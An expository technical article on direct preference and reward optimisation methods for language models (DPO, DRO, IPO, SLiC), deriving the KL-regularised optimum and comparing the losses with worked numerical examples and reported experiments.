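# Direct preference and direct reward optimisation for language models

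## The KL-regularised training problem and its exact solution

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and direct reward optimisation (DRO) are methods for fine-tuning a language model on judgements of its responses, such as a person's choice between two answers, a user's thumbs-up, or the outcome of a program's tests. Developers have traditionally used such judgements in reinforcement learning, where the model generates responses, a scorer rates them, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct methods have the same goal but can skip this loop by minimising an ordinary loss function over existing responses, much as supervised training does.

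Direct preference and direct reward optimisation work because the training objective, average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model, has an exact solution. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, but it satisfies a short equation, and a loss function can penalise departures from that equation.

### The objective

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in view of all the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response:

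$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a distribution over actions. Here the policy $\pi$ is the model and the action is an entire response. A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores the response. It often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) mention other sources in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, including unit tests for generated code and textual entailment (whether a document supports a summary of it).

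Maximising expected reward alone can make a model's responses less varied, even when the reward is accurate. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimal policy under this objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. A perfectly trained model would then answer every request for a poem with the same poem. Better exploration or a more accurate reward would not help, because nothing in the objective favours varied responses.

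The standard remedy is to tie the policy to a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the log-ratio of a response. It is positive where the policy has raised the response's probability above the reference and negative where it has lowered it. Its average over the policy's own responses is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The training objective, for one prompt, is then

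$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

and training maximises its average over prompts. The positive number $\beta$ is an exchange rate: one unit of divergence costs $\beta$ units of reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. The expression inside the last pair of square brackets is the regularised reward.

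The penalty preserves diversity, and it also keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the reward model is accurate only on such text. The case for the penalty is weaker when the reward comes from a checker that compares a mathematical answer with the correct one. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that KL penalties have become less common in training for reasoning, and that many such projects switch them off. Everything below requires $\beta>0$.

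### The usual pipeline and what it costs

The procedure that Rafailov and colleagues set out to simplify has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses. They then collect pairs of responses, ask people which response in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to these preferences. Finally, they maximise $J$ by reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

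By Lambert's count, that last stage needs the policy, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL term. PPO adds a value model, another large network that predicts the reward still to come at each token. The expectation in $J$ is over responses from the current policy, which changes with every update, so training requires generating new responses throughout. For reasoning models, which produce long outputs, this generation takes most of the training time. *Seer* (2025), a paper on speeding up such training, reports 63 to 87 per cent of the time per iteration in three production workloads. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), collects earlier measurements of roughly 70 and 85 per cent, and of over 90 per cent where outputs are long.

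Direct methods differ in which parts of this procedure they remove. DPO and its relatives need no reward function, only a record of which response in each pair somebody preferred. DRO and contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) need a score for every response in the data, but it can come from a user's rating or a test result instead of a learned reward model. All of these methods can train on stored responses.

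### Deriving the optimal policy

Fix a prompt, and suppose for the moment that $\pi$ can be any probability distribution over responses, whether or not a neural network could represent it. The derivation in Rafailov and colleagues rewrites $J$ until it contains a KL divergence to a new distribution. Taking a factor of $-\beta$ out of the objective, and writing the difference of logarithms as the logarithm of a fraction, gives

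$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Since $r/\beta=\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move into the denominator of the fraction:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator is not a probability distribution. Its values over all responses add up to some number other than one. That number is the partition function,

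$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

and dividing by it produces a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

Now replace the denominator by $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$. The factor $Z(x)$ does not depend on $y$, so it comes out of the expectation, and what remains is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

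Only the second term depends on $\pi$. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the unique maximiser is $\pi=\pi^*$.

The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. On their account, training a network on $J$ fits an approximation to that posterior, and they argue that this explains the KL penalty better than treating it as an addition to reward maximisation. If rewards are finite, $\pi^*$ gives a response zero probability exactly when the reference does.

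### The partition function and the soft value

The solution to the training problem fits on one line, but it is hard to use because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens, and each would need a reward.

$Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses from the reference policy, but averaging a few hundred samples can give a poor estimate because the exponential magnifies differences in reward. At $\beta=0.1$, a response that scores one point higher counts about 22,000 times as much, so the average can depend heavily on rare responses that the sample probably missed. Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, which makes the closed form hard to use in practice. Knowing $Z(x)$ would still not be enough to generate a response, because a language model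 writes token by token, and choosing each token according to $\pi^*$ requires a similar sum over all continuations of the text so far.

The logarithm of $Z$, scaled by $\beta$, has a name of its own, the soft value:

$$V(x)=\beta\log Z(x).$$

$V$ depends on the prompt, the reference policy and the reward function, but not on any particular response. It is also the highest score that any policy can reach on the prompt, which follows from the last form of $J$ above. It is called "soft" because it behaves like a smoothed maximum. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $V$ approaches the highest reward among the responses that the reference policy can produce, and as $\beta$ grows, $V$ falls towards the reference policy's average reward.

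Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the equation on which the direct methods rest:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)=V(x)\qquad\text{for every response } y.$$

At the optimum, the regularised reward is the same for all responses to a prompt. If two responses had different regularised rewards, shifting a little probability from the lower to the higher would improve the objective. The optimal policy therefore raises the probability of a high-reward response by exactly enough for the penalty to cancel the extra reward.

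Before this equation was used on chatbots, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for sequential decision problems with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. They called it a consistency property and also proved its converse, which makes it useful for training. The converse has a one-line proof here. Suppose a policy $\pi$ and a number $c(x)$ satisfy the equation for every response the reference can produce. Then $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp((r-c)/\beta)$, and because probabilities must add to one, $c$ must equal $V$ and $\pi$ must equal $\pi^*$. A method can therefore treat the policy and the constant as separate unknowns, reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation, and still arrive at $\pi^*$ and $V$.

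DPO, DRO and CoPG all enforce this equation. They differ in what they use in place of $r$, and in whether they cancel $V$, learn it or estimate it. The equation applies wherever a response came from, so in principle stored responses work as well as new ones. But it must hold for every response, and a real dataset contains only a handful per prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DRO, guarantees a unique optimum only if the source of the training data can produce exactly the same set of responses as the reference policy.

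Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt raises $V$ by the same amount and leaves the optimal policy $\pi^*$ unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. Preference data can never determine that constant.

### A problem with three responses

A small example from Flet-Berliac and colleagues illustrates all of this and can be worked out by hand. It has one prompt and three possible responses, with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1. The reference policy is uniform, and $\beta=0.5$.

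Dividing the rewards by $\beta$ gives 5, 4 and 2, whose exponentials are about 148.41, 54.60 and 7.39. Each reference probability is one third, so $Z=(148.41+54.60+7.39)/3\approx 70.13$ and $V=0.5\log 70.13\approx 2.125$. The optimal probabilities are the exponentials divided by their sum, roughly 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035. The table shows the consistency check for each response to more decimal places.

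| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum | Log-ratio | β × log-ratio | Reward − β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.3333 | 0.7054 | 0.7496 | 0.3748 | 2.1252 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3333 | 0.2595 | −0.2504 | −0.1252 | 2.1252 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3333 | 0.0351 | −2.2504 | −1.1252 | 2.1252 |

The second response loses probability despite its above-average reward, because that reward, 2, is below $V = 2.125$. Always giving the first response would yield a higher average reward than $\pi^*$ (2.5 compared with 2.318), but that policy's divergence of $\log 3\approx 1.099$ from the reference lowers its objective to 1.951. The objective is 1.833 for the reference policy and 2.125 for $\pi^*$, which equals $V$ as expected.

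If the third response in this example never appears in the dataset and $V$ is unknown, the equations for the first two responses fix only the ratio of their probabilities, at $e\approx 2.718$ to one. The third response could have probability 0.035 or 0.9 and both equations would hold, with a different constant in place of $V$.

### Policy gradients and baselines

Reinforcement learning does not use the closed form. It climbs $J$ by small steps along the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Write $R(y)$ for the regularised reward and drop the prompt. The objective is the sum of $\pi(y)R(y)$ over responses, and the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns its derivative into an average that samples can estimate:

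$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

This is the policy gradient. The vector $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely, and the regularised reward sets how far to go. ($R$ itself depends on $\pi$, which adds a term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi]$. That term is zero, for the reason given below.)

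The log-ratio is part of the reward here, and this placement affects training in practice. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared ways of estimating the KL term from samples, since computing it exactly would require an infeasible sum over all sequences. Of the four configurations they analysed, only the plain log-ratio in the reward gave an unbiased gradient, while the common practice of adding a different estimator directly to the loss gave a biased one. When they trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, the unbiased version was stable and produced models that did better on both mathematics and other subjects.

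Estimates of the policy gradient are noisy, and the usual cure is a baseline: a number $b$, independent of the sampled response, that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. A typical choice is the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient alone, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\sum_y\pi(y)\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

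Whatever $b$ is, it multiplies zero. A good baseline reduces the noise and a bad one adds to it, but neither moves the destination.

That argument relies on the responses coming from $\pi$, which makes the training on-policy. Training is off-policy when the responses come from any other sampling distribution $\mu$, such as human writers, another model or an older copy of the policy, and offline when the dataset is fixed. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) observes that large training systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and that the two can assign different probabilities to the same tokens even with identical parameters. Many nominally on-policy runs are therefore slightly off-policy.

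Under $\mu$ the factors no longer cancel. The sum becomes $\sum_y\mu(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which in general is not zero, so the baseline now changes the direction of the update. The three-response problem shows how badly. Let the policy have one adjustable number (a logit) per response, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The expected value of $\nabla\log\pi$ under $\mu$ is then simply $\mu-\pi$. Take $\mu=(0.1,\,0.2,\,0.7)$, one of the data distributions that Flet-Berliac and colleagues use, in which the worst response is the most common. Now start the policy at the optimum. Every response has a regularised reward of 2.125 there, so the expected update is

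$$(2.125-b)\,(\mu-\pi^*)\approx(2.125-b)\times(-0.605,\,-0.059,\,0.665).$$

If training starts at the optimal policy, an update with no baseline immediately moves away from it, lowering the logit of the best response by 1.29 and raising that of the worst by 1.41, each multiplied by the learning rate. A baseline equal to the policy's expected reward before the penalty, 2.318, has a smaller, opposite effect and pushes the best response above its optimal probability. The update is zero only when $b=V$. Richemond and colleagues therefore insist that the value function in DRO does more than reduce variance, although it appears in the formula where a baseline would.

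### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the classical correction for off-policy data. It multiplies each sample's contribution by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, which gives more weight to responses that are more probable under the current policy $\pi$ than under $\mu$. The weighted average again equals the on-policy gradient in expectation, and subtracting a baseline no longer changes that expectation.

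Importance sampling has two drawbacks. First, it requires knowing $\mu(y)$, and as Flet-Berliac and colleagues remark, nobody knows the probability that a human annotator would have written a given paragraph. Second, it has high variance. The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. A discrepancy of 1% per token, always in the same direction, becomes a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Han and Hu note that for long outputs the ratios can span several orders of magnitude, so that a few samples dominate the batch. PPO limits the variance by clipping the ratios and reusing only recent responses, so it still needs a steady supply of new ones.

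*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) considers any policy gradient on data from $\mu$ with some weight on each response and a baseline that depends only on the prompt. It proves that with a KL penalty, the optimal policy can be a resting point of such an update only if, at the optimum, the weights are importance ratios for the full response (up to a constant factor) or the baseline equals the soft value $V$. Without the penalty, the weights must be importance ratios, except on responses whose reward equals the baseline. The theorem does not show that training reaches the resting point, but it does explain why a method that does not use probabilities under $\mu$ must either use the correct $V$ or make $V$ cancel.

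## Learning from ranked pairs: DPO, IPO and related losses

Any two responses to the same prompt share the same soft value $V(x)$, so subtracting one response's consistency equation from the other's cancels it. The resulting equation relates the policy to the difference between the two rewards. Human comparisons provide information about this difference, since they show which response people prefer and, by how often people agree, how clear the gap is.

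### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning choices into a loss function requires a rule that connects them to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards of two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt. The model sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$p(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad\text{where}\quad\sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

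The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With no gap, each is preferred half the time. With a gap of one, the response with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time, and with a gap of five, more than 99%. In the problem with three responses worth 2.5, 2 and 1, the best response beats the middle one 62% of the time and the worst one 82% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 73% of the time.

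The model gives every response a single score, so it cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also does not allow for ties.

In each ranked pair, $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ is the one that lost. The conventional pipeline fits a reward model $r$ to these pairs by maximum likelihood, minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$.

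### The DPO loss

DPO applies the same loss to the policy itself. Define the margin of a pair as the difference between its two log-ratios:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

For the optimal policy, each reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus $V(x)$. Subtracting gives

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\big(\beta\,\text{log-ratio}_w+V(x)\big)-\big(\beta\,\text{log-ratio}_l+V(x)\big)=\beta\Delta.$$

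The Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice is therefore $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and maximum likelihood yields the loss of Rafailov and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

Computing the loss takes four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of both responses under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its two numbers for the whole dataset in advance. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory by about half.

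Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward, $\beta$ times a log-ratio, can represent every preference pattern that Bradley–Terry rewards can produce. They start with any reward function and subtract its soft value for a prompt from the reward of every response to that prompt. This leaves the gaps between rewards, and therefore the preferences, unchanged. The new reward is exactly $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy.

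DPO's link to reinforcement learning depends less on the Bradley–Terry assumption than the derivation suggests. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy even when no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences, provided the reward-model loss has a minimum. Both methods then converge on the policy for the best-fitting scores, but without the Bradley–Terry assumption we can no longer claim that those scores are the true rewards.

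### What an update does

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, so the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A training step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, but both can fall together because the loss depends only on the difference between them. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, the probability under the current implicit reward that the loser is preferred. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair with $\beta\Delta=3$ has a weight of 0.05, and a pair with $\beta\Delta=-3$ has a weight of 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

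The margin measures movement away from the reference, so a policy can have a positive margin on a pair and still be more likely to generate the losing response if the reference strongly favoured that response.

With unlimited Bradley–Terry data covering every pair of responses, minimising the DPO loss gives the exact solution to the KL-regularised problem. The three-response example confirms this. At $\beta=0.5$, the reward gap of 0.5 between the best and middle responses requires a margin of 1, and the gap of 1.5 between the best and worst requires a margin of 3. With a uniform reference, the only probabilities with those log-differences are 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035.

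### Near-certain preferences

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer one response to another. The DPO loss for that pair is lowest at

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the same condition in terms of probabilities. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the winner rather than the loser by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. If people are evenly split, the odds don't change. At $\beta=0.1$ and $p=0.8$, they grow about a millionfold.

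The expression grows without bound as $p$ approaches one, and Azar and colleagues based their case against DPO on this. If everybody prefers $y$ to $y'$, only an infinite reward gap fits the data, and the optimal policy gives $y'$ a probability of zero. This holds for every value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty has no effect.

Unanimity among all possible judges is rare, but unanimity in a dataset is not. Even where 80% of people would prefer $y$, three independent labels all favour it about half the time, and a single label always makes the observed preference 0 or 1. Developers also select for clear cases. Chen and colleagues point out that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar quality, while the Qwen2 team had a reward model pick the best and worst of several samples. There is a practical reason for doing so. When Chen and colleagues added near-ties to DPO's training data in two translation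 tasks and one summarisation task, the models stayed closer to the reference and performed worse at almost every level of KL divergence. (Two variants of DPO that give ties their own probability avoided the loss in quality.)

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three responses and one recorded comparison for each pair, in which $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$, and $a$ beat $c$. They trained a small softmax policy for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. Under DPO, the policy converged on always giving $a$, whatever the value of $\beta$. DPO also drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero. They consider this second case more common in real data, because when the space of responses is huge and the dataset is small, many responses appear once and lose.

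In the conventional pipeline, developers regularise the reward model and it underfits the data, so its scores stay finite and the policy that maximises them stays nearer the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this partial, accidental protection.

How much this matters for a language model depends on how close training gets to the minimum. The weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ shrinks as a pair separates, and training that uses each pair once or twice stops long before any margin becomes infinite. Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as a remedy. But the number of training steps then partly determines how far the policy moves, so $\beta$ no longer has its meaning from the derivation.

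### IPO and its finite target

Azar and colleagues trace the trouble to what the training objective rewards. They write a general objective in which the policy generates $y$, a fixed sampling distribution $\mu$ generates an opponent $y'$, and a non-decreasing function $\Psi$ converts the probability of winning into a reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(p(y\succ y'))\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

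With $\Psi(p)=\log(p/(1-p))$ and Bradley–Terry preferences, the optimum is the same as DPO's. This $\Psi$ has no upper bound, and raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it by about as much as raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.91.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(p)=p$ instead. The reward for a response is now its expected preference $p(y\succ\mu)$, the share of comparisons it would win against responses from $\mu$. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO in the same way, as ordinary KL-regularised training with an unusual reward, taking the opponents from the reference policy. The closed form from the general problem carries over:

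$$\pi^*_{\text{IPO}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{p(y\succ\mu)}{\beta}\right).$$

Since a win rate lies between 0 and 1, no margin at the optimum can exceed $1/\beta$.

The remaining step is a loss that needs only recorded choices. At the optimum, the margin between $y$ and $y'$ equals $(p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu))/\beta$, but a dataset contains who won each comparison and not these win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that a squared loss has the same minimum if its target is simply $1/\beta$ when $y$ won and 0 when it lost. The proof requires that both responses come independently from $\mu$, because it relies on swapping them. Each recorded pair can then enter the loss in both orders, once as a win and once as a loss, and the average is

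$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\Delta-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+\Delta^2\Big]=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

The last term is a constant, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

Every pair has the same finite target of $1/(2\beta)$, and the loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short. If people disagree and a pair appears in the data in both orders, the opposing targets are averaged. For a prompt with only two responses, the margin settles at $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$. The table below compares the two methods in that case, at $\beta=0.1$.

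| Share preferring the winner | DPO margin | DPO multiplies the odds by | IPO margin | IPO multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 58 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 1.0 million | 3 | 20 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.9 | 134 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5 | 148 |

In the experiment with $a$, $b$ and $c$, IPO's policy stayed near the uniform reference when $\beta$ was large. The loss sets the same target gap in log-probability for all three pairs, but these targets cannot all be met, because if $a$ is one gap above $b$ and $b$ is one gap above $c$, then $a$ is two gaps above $c$. The least-squares compromise puts neighbouring responses $1/(3\beta)$ apart. At $\beta=1$ this gives probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

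*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, because IPO's target is fixed, a policy can reach zero loss and still rank the losing response above the winner. This happens when the reference gives the loser a log-probability more than $1/(2\beta)$ above the winner's. At $\beta=0.1$ the threshold is a probability ratio of about 148, which is not much between two answers of several hundred tokens each. Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants from $\beta$, since a penalty that limits how far the policy moves from the reference will sometimes prevent a needed correction.

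### What IPO gives up

IPO's optimum generally differs from the solution of the original problem, even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the three-response example, suppose the responses being compared are drawn uniformly. The best response wins 64.7% of its comparisons, the middle one 53.6% and the worst 31.7%, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. Dividing these win rates by $\beta=0.5$, exponentiating and normalising gives the IPO policy.

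| Response | Reward | Expected preference | Exact solution, also DPO's | IPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, β = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.5 | 0.647 | 0.705 | 0.43 | 0.705 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.536 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.259 |
| Worst | 1 | 0.317 | 0.035 | 0.22 | 0.036 |

The IPO policy in the fifth column scores 1.976 on the original objective at $\beta=0.5$, about halfway between the reference's 1.833 and the optimum's 2.125.

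The last column suggests that most of this shortfall comes from the difference in scale between win rates and rewards. Win rates cover a much narrower range, so the same $\beta$ restrains IPO more, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.11 brings IPO almost exactly to the solution. The match is this good only because the rewards are close together, where $\sigma$ is nearly a straight line. If the best response had a reward of 10, it would already win almost every comparison. Raising that reward to 20 would barely change the IPO policy, but the exact solution would multiply the response's odds by another $e^{20}$. IPO therefore discards information about how much better a response is if the scores measure something real, but not if they are only a device for explaining choices, since people would choose the same way in both cases.

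IPO's optimum also depends on the sampling distribution $\mu$, because a response's win rate depends on its opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the optimal policy as an explicit function of the preference probabilities, the reference and $\mu$. The effect of $\mu$ can be small. If 70% of the opponents in the example are copies of the worst response, 20% of the middle one and 10% of the best, the IPO probabilities at $\beta=0.5$ move by less than one percentage point. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, DPO's optimum does not depend on $\mu$, as long as $\mu$ covers every response. If preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, for example by forming cycles, DPO's best-fitting scores depend on which pairs appear most often.

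### One family of losses

DPO and IPO differ only in the function they apply to $\beta\Delta$. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, observe that predicting which response wins is a binary classification problem, for which statisticians have long used a range of convex losses. Any such function $f$ that slopes downwards at zero gives a preference loss

$$\mathcal{L}_f(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

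The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss, familiar from support vector machines, gives SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). SLiC is slightly older than DPO, and Lambert calls it the first modern direct alignment algorithm, though it did not catch on. Its original form had no reference policy in the margin. In the version given in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the loss penalised the model unless the winner's raw log-probability exceeded the loser's by a fixed amount, and a separate supervised term on good responses kept the model from drifting. Later work divided by the reference probabilities, according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), and that version belongs to the same family as DPO and IPO.

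| Method | f(u), with u = βΔ | Slope at u = 0 | Slope at u = 3 | Effect on a well-separated pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) | −0.5 | −0.05 | Keeps widening the margin, ever more weakly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − u) | −1 | 0 | Leaves the pair alone once u reaches 1 |
| IPO | (u − ½)² | −1 | +5 | Pulls the margin back towards 1/(2β) |

Tang and colleagues write IPO's function as $(u-1)^2$, which doubles the target to $1/\beta$. Anyone copying a value of $\beta$ between papers has to allow for this factor of two.

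Other textbook losses behave like one of these three. The exponential loss, which AdaBoost minimises, keeps increasing the margin between the two responses, as DPO does. A squared loss that is zero once the margin reaches its target stops increasing it there, as SLiC does.

Near the reference the smooth losses are almost interchangeable. Tang and colleagues expand $f$ around $\Delta=0$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\Delta)]\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

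Because $f'(0)$ is negative, the linear term favours larger margins, while the quadratic term penalises departure from the reference. Their balance depends on $\beta\,|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. The ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ is ½ for the logistic function and 2 for IPO's squared function, so IPO regularises about four times as strongly as DPO at the same $\beta$. This difference explains most of the adjustment from 0.5 to 0.11 in the three-response example.

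The quadratic term differs from the KL penalty because it averages over pairs in the dataset, whereas the gradient of the KL divergence involves the same squared quantity averaged over the policy's own responses. A policy could therefore stay close to the reference on every response in the dataset but move away from it on the responses it generates. Tang and colleagues tracked both measures in a summarisation task. The two rose together while the policy was near the reference, but no longer did so when $\beta$ was small and the policy moved far from it. Even where they rose together, the KL divergence was about ten times as large, so a small change in the quadratic term, which the loss controls, can mean a large change in the KL divergence.

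To compare the losses, they trained summarisation models for 20,000 steps at many values of $\beta$ and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For each loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. The curves had similar shapes and peak heights. The best $\beta$ was around 1 for the squared losses and nearer 10 for most others, a difference in the direction that the expansion predicts. In a separate evaluation of 2,000 summaries by a prompted PaLM 2 model, the choice of $\beta$ again mattered more than the choice of $f$. The problem that Azar and colleagues identified does occur at the minimum of the loss, but on this task tuning $\beta$ and stopping training in time were enough to control it.

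### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters, in three settings. The most controlled was writing positive film reviews with GPT-2-large, where a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences and also served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. Both methods optimise the same objective, so the difference reflects how well each one optimises it.

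The experiment on summarising Reddit posts started from GPT-J and used GPT-4 to compare each model's output with a summary written by a person. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to the level of the untuned model, while DPO's declined much less. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When the same two models summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

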